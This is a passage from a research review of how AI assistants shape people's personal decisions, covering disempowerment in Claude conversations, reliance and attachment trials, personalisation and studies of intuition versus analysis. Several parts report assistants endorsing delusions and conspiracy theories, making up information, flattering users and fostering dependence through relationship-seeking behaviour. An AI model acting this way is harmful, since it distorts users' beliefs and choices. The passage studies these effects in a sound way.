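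Some of the apparent under-reporting may arise because Gemini classified questions by their wording, while participants may have gone by what they remembered wanting. Gemini would label "Was my manager unfair?" as a request for a verdict, but the person who typed it might remember looking for another point of view. The tool also described the two styles to participants as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would want to score highly on the first. When asked how they would like an AI to handle personal questions, 24 participants wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned towards support and only six leaned towards being told what to do.

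### When a conversation could lead someone astray

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, looking for cases more worrying than asking an assistant to plan an evening. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

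Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort their picture of reality. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, which would distort their value judgment. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't say what they think, which they might send because they are short of time. Their beliefs and values would then be intact, but the action would not really be their own.

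A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion, which they had Claude Opus 4.5 rate as none, mild, moderate or severe. They report a rate of 0.076% for severe potential for reality distortion, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for the other two kinds. The table's more specific figures for those two come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an unofficial summary of the research.

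| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user outsources many decisions and actions across their life | About 1 in 6,000 |

When moderate cases are counted along with severe ones, action distortion becomes the most common kind. Sharma and colleagues counted 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it, just under 1% of the total, compared with 7,883 for value judgment distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

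Users typically asked for what they got. They sought verdicts on their partners and colleagues, asked for word-for-word scripts to send to someone they were dating, and rarely pushed back on the answers. Reality distortion came mostly from the assistant endorsing beliefs the user already held. It tended to escalate during a conversation, while the other two kinds of distortion tended to stay at the same level.

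These rates are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of them would be false positives. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The first round of screening also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the rates too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

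The ratings of potential also include people who were content to delegate and came to no harm. For clearer evidence of harm, the researchers looked for signs in the conversations that a distortion had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me"). Others had ended relationships or filed documents because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chat to report that its advice went badly.

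### Why assistants keep giving verdicts

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

Users rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, but above average when they had come to believe something false. This makes sense, because people who still hold a false belief have no reason to object to it, while those who sent a message can come to regret it. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would catch some of the regretted messages but miss most of the false beliefs.

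Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in this feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

Users seem to like disempowering replies, so training on approval could reinforce the habit of giving verdicts, much as it can reinforce flattery. But Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies was roughly neutral, neither favouring disempowering replies nor discouraging them. When they used it to choose among 32 candidate replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over, its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random.

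Users' expectations may also play a part. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a partner. When the researchers described the partner as an AI, 20.0% of participants' messages were oracle requests, compared with 11.1% when they described it as another participant. The partner was an AI in both cases, but the researchers had instructed it to write like a person in the second, so people may have asked for fewer verdicts because the AI answered differently.

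In a separate three-week trial with 1,015 people, those with a sycophantic assistant made slightly more oracle requests than those with a balanced one (5.4% of messages against 4.4%). People whose assistant constantly challenged them also made slightly more (5.5%), so flattery can't be the whole explanation.

Cheng and colleagues then tried to make models give fewer verdicts. One method was to state the user's goal in the prompt. Models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, and more when told that the user wanted a quick answer. The researchers also let the models guess the goal. About half the time, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed that the user wanted a quick answer, whereas four small open models almost never did.

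The other method trained the small models further on pairs of replies, rewarding the less oracular reply in each pair. This worked about as well as the added sentence. With both methods, though, the models that gave the fewest verdicts got the lowest quality scores from an automated rater.

People were also lukewarm about the less oracular replies. When 198 people compared them with the originals, those asked which they preferred chose the less oracular reply 46% of the time. Those asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time, which is not reliably different from an even split. If people barely see the benefit even when asked about it, an assistant that withholds verdicts from everyone will probably annoy many users. The researchers did not test whether people who received the less oracular replies then thought more for themselves.

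### Do people act on the advice, and does it help?

Usage logs usually end before anyone acts on the advice, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) includes a later follow-up. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

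In the control group, where people had only talked about their hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the AI's advice. People may be happy to act on small suggestions, or they may give researchers the answer they think is expected. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore a better guide to what serious advice adds than the headline figure of three in four.

In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, participants reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no reliable sign that they followed it less often than trivial advice. To measure the stakes, the researchers had a language model rate each piece of advice on how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was. However, most participants brought fairly minor problems, and the researchers filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them.

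Acting on the advice did not make people measurably happier than chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of mood and well-being. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change tend both to take suggestions and to feel better.

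This is weak evidence that the advice was useless. Three weeks is a short time for a new career plan to produce results, and a well-being questionnaire doesn't measure whether the problem has gone away. Someone who finally books a medical appointment on GPT-4o's advice may have made the right decision even if they are more anxious for a while.

Financial advice can be judged more directly, because researchers can work out where it would lead. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, following AI's advice would bring people closer to the saving, spending and investing patterns that standard economic models recommend. The AI was worse at adjusting a person's spending after a sudden change in income. On those findings, the Denver user might do well to leave her savings plan to an assistant in an ordinary year, but she might regret relying on it if she lost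 her job.

### What changes with repeated use

The five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues offers some evidence about what happens when people keep coming back to an assistant, about which a single conversation shows little. In two groups, the assistant could draw on either a memory or a questionnaire profile, and in a third it had no information about the user.

All three groups felt closer to the assistant as the days went by, at about the same rate. They also found it more competent and useful, and said they were more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not speed up the growth in closeness, perceived competence or perceived usefulness.

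Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the topics also changed over the week, from describing an ideal relationship to planning a difficult conversation with a particular person. Advice on how to open that conversation is easier to act on than advice about ideals, so people might have reported taking more of it on the last day even if they had never used the assistant before.

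After five days in the trial, people whose assistant had memory and people whose assistant had no personal information both felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had at the start. The questionnaire group showed no such fall. By the end, they were significantly more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalised group, while the difference for friends fell just short of significance.

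The researchers suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a friend. But the questionnaire group felt just as close to their assistant as the other groups did and found it no creepier, which doesn't fit this explanation very well. Because every group used an AI, the study also cannot show how much of the fall the AI caused. A week spent thinking about old hurts and difficult conversations might itself make people warier of asking others for help.

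*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of a Llama model by adjusting its internal calculations. These ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and behaved as though it wanted a relationship. They call the warmer versions *relationship-seeking*. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and to use an assistant with or without memory of earlier chats.

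In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people with a relationship-seeking assistant felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the gap widened. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, while the most intense version put people off somewhat.

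Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern associated with dependence. They classed 23% of participants this way. They estimate that one extra person would show the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a cold one. The pattern is only a warning sign, because it is based on changes in people's ratings over a single month. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

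The trial's closest measure of handing over judgment is *reliance*, which covers acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics. In the fourth week, the gap was 10 points. Some gap is inevitable because a debate about UK policy gives people little advice to act on, but that alone doesn't explain why the gap grew.

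After a month, the researchers found no difference in emotional health or social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, between people who had used a warm assistant and those who had used a cold one. People who had spent the month on personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had talked about politics, but no worse than people who had used the AI only once. The political group had improved, for unclear reasons. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to one session or a month, so other differences between those groups may have affected the comparison.

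### What personalisation adds

In the four-week trial, memory did not make the assistant more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on people's emotional or social health. People did notice the memory, rating how much their assistant remembered at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without.

People whose assistant had memory did see it slightly more as a friend and less as a tool, by 3 points, and were more inclined to say that AI seems conscious, by 4.5 points. A relationship-seeking manner had much larger effects on the same two measures (14 and 11 points). It also made assistants without any memory seem 13 points more personalised, which suggests that an assistant can, to some extent, seem to know its user just by being friendly.

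In the five-day trial, personalisation at first appeared to make people less willing to take advice, as both personalised groups reported lower uptake than the unpersonalised group after the first session. Uptake then rose faster in the questionnaire group than in the others, but by the published estimates, about half of its original gap with the unpersonalised group remained on the fifth day.

The first-session comparison has a flaw, which Akbulut and colleagues explain in a footnote. On the first day, the assistant with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it had no more information about its users than the unpersonalised one. But its system prompt was different, with long instructions on how to tailor replies and work in personal details subtly. Uptake in the memory group was still almost as low as in the questionnaire group. The prompt's wording probably explains the memory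 group's result, and it could explain much of the questionnaire group's too.

Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that people may be put off by an assistant that seems to know them before they have built any rapport with it. That could be true of the questionnaire group, but it seems unlikely to apply to an assistant that had no information about the user. A fairer test would have given the unpersonalised assistant the same instructions and an empty profile. Jain and colleagues' study of memory profiles and sycophancy had the same problem.

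Luettgau and colleagues found the opposite effect. When GPT-4o had people's personal details, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The true difference could plausibly be from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. People advised by the personalised version also had slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those advised by the unpersonalised one, though no better than people who had chatted about hobbies.

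The two trials may have produced different results because the assistant had different information in each. Luettgau and colleagues asked people beforehand about the problem they wanted to discuss, and those answers could have made the advice more practical. The questionnaire in the five-day trial covered everything from diet to politics, and much of it had little to do with handling a strained friendship. The trials also measured different outcomes, as people in one reported weeks later what they had done, while people in the other gave their reactions the same day.

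An assistant's memory may affect what people tell it more than how they feel about it. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages, and the number grew faster from day to day in the memory group than in the unpersonalised group. This result was exploratory and was not corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did, so people may be adding to an assistant's user model faster than they realise.

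## Do assistants displace intuition and emotion with analysis?

People tell assistants a lot about how they feel, and assistants mostly respond with analysis, such as factors to weigh, options to compare, or a recommendation with reasons. One worry is that this crowds out feelings and hunches that ought to count. This worry combines three different claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

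Psychologists commonly distinguish *intuition*, a fast judgment made without conscious steps, from *deliberation*, which is slow and works through reasons. Emotion is separate, though it often influences intuition. Suppose the Denver user is considering another firm's offer of $57,000, which is $5,000 less than she earns now, for work she expects to like better. Her dread of work on Sunday evenings is an emotion. Her hunch that the other firm is badly run is an intuition. Working out whether she could still pay her rent is deliberation.

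| Claim | What happens to the job decision | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants make people reason more and feel less | She compares pay, commute and prospects in a table the assistant drew up, and the dread drops out | People with an assistant think for longer, and their feelings predict their choices less well than when they decide alone |
| Assistants replace both intuition and reasoning | She asks whether to leave, reads "stay another year", and stays | Choices follow the assistant's answer whichever way it points, with little checking |
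| Assistants lend reasons to what people already felt | She had as good as resigned already, and comes away with five arguments for it | Choices match the way people leaned beforehand, and only their reasons and confidence change |

If someone resigns after an hour's conversation with an assistant, she may have reasoned her way to the decision, followed the assistant's advice, or found support for what she already wanted to do. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using only a record of what people finally chose. They would need to know which way she was leaning beforehand, and they would need to vary what the assistant advised.

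### Reasoning more and feeling less

People describe themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI is assessing them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. Most of the studies were about applying for a job, a college place or a research pool. In one, 513 people said how they would approach a task as part of a college application. On seven-point scales, those who expected an AI to judge them averaged 6.00 for an analytical approach and 4.20 for an intuitive one, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for those who expected a human judge.

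The effect was modest but appeared repeatedly, including when something was at stake. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight qualities by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they got into a research pool. They ranked the analytical qualities slightly higher when an algorithm would judge them. Goergen and colleagues also asked some people to describe themselves without being assessed. These people averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those assessed by a human and 5.85 for those assessed by an AI, which suggests that people present themselves as more analytical to any assessor, but especially to an AI.

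People seem to play up their analytical side because they believe AI values it. In one version of the ranking task, some participants first wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuitions. These participants did not play up their analytical side, and even ranked analytical qualities a little lower than people with a human assessor did.

None of this shows that anyone thought differently. The University of St.Gallen's press release *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) describes a "changed thinking style", but the researchers measured how people described themselves to an assessor they wanted to impress. Someone asking for advice has no such motive. The Denver user might still carry the belief over and describe her job in terms of pay and prospects because those seem like things a computer can use. The assistant's analysis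 would then leave out her dread because she hadn't mentioned it. This is a guess, and the many people who confide in assistants about their relationships don't seem to hold back in this way.

Geleilate and Humberd (2024) report in *GenAI tools and decision-making*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article, that managers who used ChatGPT on a problem about employees' behaviour and working conditions were more likely to propose control-oriented solutions than people-oriented ones. They attribute this to AI systems' emphasis on efficiency, predictability and data.

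But a controlling solution isn't necessarily an analytical one. A manager can order closer monitoring out of anger, or study resignation figures and decide that staff need shorter shifts. The managers may also have copied what ChatGPT proposed, in which case it replaced their reasoning rather than adding to it. People also think of controlling their staff without ChatGPT's help. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How ChatGPT Can and Can’t Help Managers Design Better Job Roles* describes people's answers to a similar problem. Some aimed at "fixing the worker", for instance by discreetly watching how fast the person moved. That research concluded that ChatGPT could improve such decisions.

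Perhaps assistants encourage analysis because both people and language models rate it highly. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies in which people or language models rated imaginary reasoners. Both gave higher ratings to reasoners who thought slowly and carefully than to those who followed their intuition, even when the two were equally accurate. When people could win £1 by betting on which of four reasoners would solve a problem, 76.8% backed the accurate deliberator and 21.6% the accurate intuitive thinker. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, both now old models, gave similar ratings to the human participants.

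A model that has absorbed this preference for deliberate thinking might write in a deliberate style, and users might trust it more as a result. Assistants could plausibly favour analysis for this reason, but nobody in these studies took advice from a model. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, that the research measured beliefs about good thinking, not how well intuition or deliberation works. De Neys and Raoelison also doubt that the preference extends to subjective matters. People don't usually consider someone more rigorous for deliberating at length about whether they love their partner.

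One small experiment did observe people while they were deciding. Molina-Perez, Cortes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligent Tools on Decision Making*, recorded the brain activity of people playing a card game with and without suggestions from an AI tool. The paper gives the number of players as 54 in one place and 27 in another. In the easy version of the game, players largely ignored the tool. In the hard version, players without the tool seemed to give up, choosing faster and faster over 100 rounds without scoring any better. Players with the tool scored higher, took longer to choose and showed more brain activity, and almost none of them simply followed its suggestions.

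The researchers had expected the tool to reduce brain activity, so the increase gives some support to the idea that AI can make people think more. But people did the extra thinking instead of giving up, and there is no sign that it replaced feeling. Some of the activity may also have come from reading more numbers on the screen.

### Replacing both intuition and reasoning

There is much better evidence that people sometimes let an AI answer for them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this *cognitive surrender*, a form of deferral in which the AI's answer overrides both intuition and deliberation.

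The three main experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants in the AI groups could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The first experiment involved 359 people.

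| Situation | Share of puzzles people solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI available and giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Having the AI also raised their average confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, and confidence did not fall reliably among those who had received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

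The 79.8% figure is easy to misread as the share of people whom the AI led astray. Most people get these puzzles wrong on their own, so many of those who took the wrong answer would have reached it anyway. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many:

- Suppose people who didn't consult the AI on a puzzle did as well as the group with no AI, and solved 45.8%.
- To bring the overall figure down to 31.5%, people who consulted the AI and got the wrong answer must have solved about 19%.
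- If they too would have solved 45.8% without help, the AI cost them about 27 percentage points.

On these assumptions, about a third of the people who adopted a wrong answer would otherwise have been right. The real share could be lower, since people probably turned to the AI on the puzzles they found hardest.

The AI's wrong answer was always the intuitive one. If someone thought "10 cents", saw the AI give the same answer and typed it in, the AI had confirmed their intuition and added an explanation, not replaced it. That is closer to the claim that assistants give people reasons for what they already think. The clearest evidence of replacement is therefore the improvement in the table. When the AI gave the right answer, it overrode a tempting intuition often enough to raise scores by 25 points.

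Shaw and Nave also infer what people were thinking from their answers. They count participants as surrendering whenever they adopt a wrong answer from the AI, and as still reasoning whenever they successfully reject one. But a participant could adopt a wrong answer after reading the AI's explanation carefully and finding it convincing, or reject one on a whim.

In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them straight away whether they were right. The share of the AI's wrong answers that participants rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3% with these incentives, and Shaw and Nave conclude that money and feedback reduce surrender. However, these participants also did much better on the puzzle they solved without AI. Their accuracy fell from 64.2% without AI to 45.5% when the AI was wrong, a loss of 19 points, while the other participants' accuracy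 fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a loss of 12. The incentives seem mainly to have made people better at puzzles, and there is no sign that they limited the damage from wrong AI answers, though the comparison is imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle alone.

By the figures in the table, people with access to the AI would do better than people without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, so following it wasn't a foolish policy either. It was right half the time in the experiment, and would surely have done far better without the hidden instructions. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) found that ChatGPT models avoided most traps of this kind and easily outperformed people. Shaw accepts the point in an interview about the research, Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, and says that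 switching off thought can often be good, though not in high-stakes areas such as education and health care.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) question in *Before You Think* whether the phenomenon is new. Patients accept a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and busy people accept a colleague's recommendation because the colleague sounds sure. These critics expect that Shaw and Nave would have found much the same if a confident human adviser had given the same answers. The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't test this. Even if the critics are right, a person can put far more questions to an assistant in a day than to a doctor.

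Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues are more concerned about influence that begins before a person starts to think. Their example, which they call speculative, is watches and rings that monitor the body and notify wearers that they are tired or stressed. Wearers who get used to this may check the device instead of asking themselves whether they are tired. In the job example, an app might tell the Denver user that her stress on Sundays is normal for her age group before she has decided what to make of it. This would displace her feeling more thoroughly than a table of pros and cons would, because even her description of the feeling would come from the app.

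### What only the user knows

The puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, but in most personal decisions the user knows things that the assistant doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge.

The researchers had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again, earning a small bonus each time they were right. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI could see ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. Some participants saw only the AI's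 recommendation, while others also saw a brief or long version of its reasoning.

| What people saw | Agreement with the AI when it lacked the personality rating | Gain in accuracy from having that rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief reasoning | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Long reasoning | 81.7% | 15.0 |

Seeing the reasoning made people agree more with an AI that they knew lacked the most important fact. The effect is small, and everyone still benefited a great deal from the extra rating. The harm may also be smaller than the last column suggests. Seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea, which left them less room to improve in the second.

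Like the personality rating, the Denver user's dread is something the assistant has no access to unless she types it in. But participants saw the rating as a number from 1 to 5, and knew exactly how past candidates with each score had fared. A feeling has no score, and she might find it harder to hold on to against a page of sensible argument, or she might hold on to it more stubbornly because it is hers. The experiment doesn't show which.

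### Lending reasons to a feeling

A conversation with an assistant can also change someone's reasons for a decision without changing the decision. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) points out that people often mistake an intuitive judgment for careful reasoning. An assistant makes that mistake easier by writing out the reasoning for them.

Suppose the Denver user types on a Sunday night, "I can't face another month there. Would it be reasonable to leave?" The assistant replies that burnout is serious, that she would enjoy the new work more, and that she can afford the pay cut. If she had asked on payday whether she would be mad to give up $5,000 a year, it might have told her with equal justification that the savings matter, that new jobs often disappoint, and that her current employer may improve. Her mood would have determined the conclusion both times, but she would remember having thought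 it through.

The claim that people use assistants to rationalise decisions after the fact has the least direct evidence. Shaw and Nave's theory includes this as one of several routes a decision can take, but their experiments did not test it. The closest evidence comes from research on sycophancy, in which agreeable chatbots left people more certain of views they already held. This fits the claim but doesn't establish it, because those people may have had good reasons for their views to begin with. A better test would have people with a real decision pending consult an assistant at randomly chosen moments over several weeks, and check whether its arguments changed with their mood.

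An explanation that comes after a feeling can still be useful, because a feeling is hard to check until it is put into words. If someone feels dread and her assistant suggests that it is really about Monday's meeting with one manager, she can see whether it lifts when that manager is on holiday.

Personalisation could matter a good deal here, but few studies test any of the three claims with personalised assistants. The assistant in Shaw and Nave's experiments had no profile of its users, and they list memory and personalisation among the factors that might change their results. The AI in the hiring experiment had information about the candidates but not about the person making the decision. Participants in the studies of AI assessment received no advice. An assistant with "unhappy at work" in its memory could start arguing for leaving her job before the Denver user has said how she feels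 today. But if it also remembers that she was just as miserable in her last two jobs, it could point out a pattern that she might overlook in her current mood and that a generic assistant wouldn't know about. Which of these happens more often is unknown.

### When intuition is reliable

Whether displacing intuition is a loss depends on how good the intuition was. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuitive judgment, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, one of whom pulled a crew out of a burning house, without being able to say why, moments before the floor collapsed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation is regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen and the person has had a real chance to learn those signs through long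 practice and prompt feedback. How confident someone feels is not a good guide to whether these conditions hold.

Kahneman and Klein's paper reconciles two bodies of research and does not report a new experiment. Its conditions for trusting intuition can be hard to apply in advance, since it may take years of records to find out whether an environment is regular. They also accept that simple formulas often beat human judgment, both when the signs are too faint for people to use consistently and when they are so clear that people err only through lapses of attention.

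By this standard, the Denver user's hunch about the other firm is weak. She has changed jobs only a few times, it took her months to learn how each one turned out, and she never found out what would have happened if she had stayed. Her dread reflects her present job, which she has had years to observe, so it is better evidence of what that job is like for her. It is much poorer evidence of what causes her misery or whether changing jobs would end it.

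### Can listing reasons make a choice worse?

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that analysing the reasons for a preference could make people's judgments agree less with those of experts. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), they had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who didn't list reasons agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.11 for those who did.

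A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993) measured how satisfied people were with their choice, which is a better test of what they like than whether they agree with experts about jam. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had listed their reasons were less satisfied with it when the researchers rang them a few weeks later. They had also more often picked a humorous poster over an Impressionist painting. It is easier to explain why a poster is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with, and Wilson suggests that people asked for reasons give the ones that are easy to put into words, then choose accordingly.

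If that's right, an assistant might have the same effect on the job decision, because salary, commute and pension are easier to put in a table than the feeling of being among people she likes. But the assistant could also find words for something she had been unable to express, which would reduce the problem. The experiments don't show which would happen, because the students had to find their own reasons.

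These were small studies of students making minor choices, and a related but more ambitious claim has held up poorly. In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people chose better between complicated products when a puzzle distracted them than when they spent the time thinking. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people in 2015 and found no such advantage. They also combined the earlier results and concluded that the apparent benefit came from studies with too few participants. It would therefore be unwise to advise people choosing a career to distract themselves instead of thinking it through.

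### Do people need emotion to decide?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that good decisions depend on emotion. Damasio's patients had damage to part of the front of the brain that helps connect emotion with choice. They did well on intelligence tests and could discuss their options fluently, but they made bad decisions that ruined their lives. Damasio offered one of them a choice of two dates for the next appointment. The patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather, then accepted at once when Damasio named a date.

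In Damasio's theory, past experience attaches bodily feelings to options, and these feelings rule out bad choices before reasoning begins. The main experimental support comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, the same kind of card game that Molina-Perez and colleagues used. Players draw from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and seemed to avoid it before they could explain why. Damasio's patients showed no such reaction and kept losing.

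Other researchers have offered explanations that rely less on emotion. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that those who were choosing well usually knew which decks were better, so their bodily reactions may not have come before conscious knowledge. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer started with a run of wins. Patients with similar damage then played normally, which suggests that they had struggled to abandon a first impression rather than lacked a warning feeling.

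The theory is therefore less secure than its fame suggests, but the criticism doesn't undermine a more modest point. The Denver user can work out by reasoning what each job would bring, but she can't choose between them without caring about some of those things more than others. Koon (2025) adds in *A Beautiful Mind* that people want something emotional from the decision itself, such as a sense of closure or freedom from regret, and may regret a bad outcome more when they can't justify the choice that led to it. If she had stayed only because the assistant said so, and the year went badly, she would have no reason of her own to justify staying.

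### What a coin toss can reveal

People who can't decide are often advised to toss a coin and notice whether the result brings relief or disappointment. Mariela Jaffé and colleagues tested a version of this in *Catalyzing Decisions* (2019) and found that people who flipped a coin reported stronger feelings about their options. An assistant's recommendation could work in the same way. If the Denver user reads "stay another year" and feels disappointed, she has learned something about what she wants, provided she notices the feeling before she reads the five paragraphs of justification underneath.

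Stronger feelings aren't necessarily truer ones, though. She might feel relieved only because the waiting was over, or disappointed because any definite answer rules out the alternative. A coin also has an advantage over an assistant for this purpose, because nobody thinks a coin knows best and so its result is easy to reject.

In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt tested whether people who are torn about a change should make it. Visitors to a website tossed a virtual coin over decisions that included leaving a job or ending a relationship. For important decisions, people whose coin came up in favour of the change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier than those whose coin came up against it. The participants were volunteers who reported their own happiness, and many did not answer the later surveys. If the result is right, people who are torn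 about a big change tend to be too cautious, and they may give too much weight to the feeling that holds them back.

### What analysis gets right

That possibility is part of a larger case for analysis, which is that it can correct feelings that are wrong about the facts. People without AI got more than half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles wrong, mostly on questions where a minute's arithmetic would have exposed the error. Similarly, the Denver user might feel that losing $5,000 a year is frightening, then work out that it comes to about $400 a month before tax and that her present commute costs half of that. Or she might feel that the loss is nothing, then discover that it is exactly what she has been saving.

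*Time Is Money*, which involved no AI, compared deliberation with intuition in financial decisions. In one study, people made better decisions when they deliberated. In two others, people had to decide repeatedly which debts to pay off, and those who relied on intuition improved more with practice. Kahneman and Klein would predict roughly this, since people can develop better intuition by making the same kind of decision repeatedly. They seldom get that much practice with decisions such as leaving a job.

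Intuition may also work better after analysis than instead of it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls redesigning the interviews that the Israeli army used to assess recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression, which predicted very little. Kahneman had them rate six traits one at a time using factual questions, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The six ratings together predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the overall score did just as well.

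For the job decision, that would mean going through the rent, the savings and the other firm's accounts before asking herself which job she wants. An assistant could do much of the first part, but it normally finishes with a recommendation. She would then form her overall impression with that recommendation already on the screen, whereas the army's interviewers had only their own notes.

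## When does an assistant's influence undermine autonomy?

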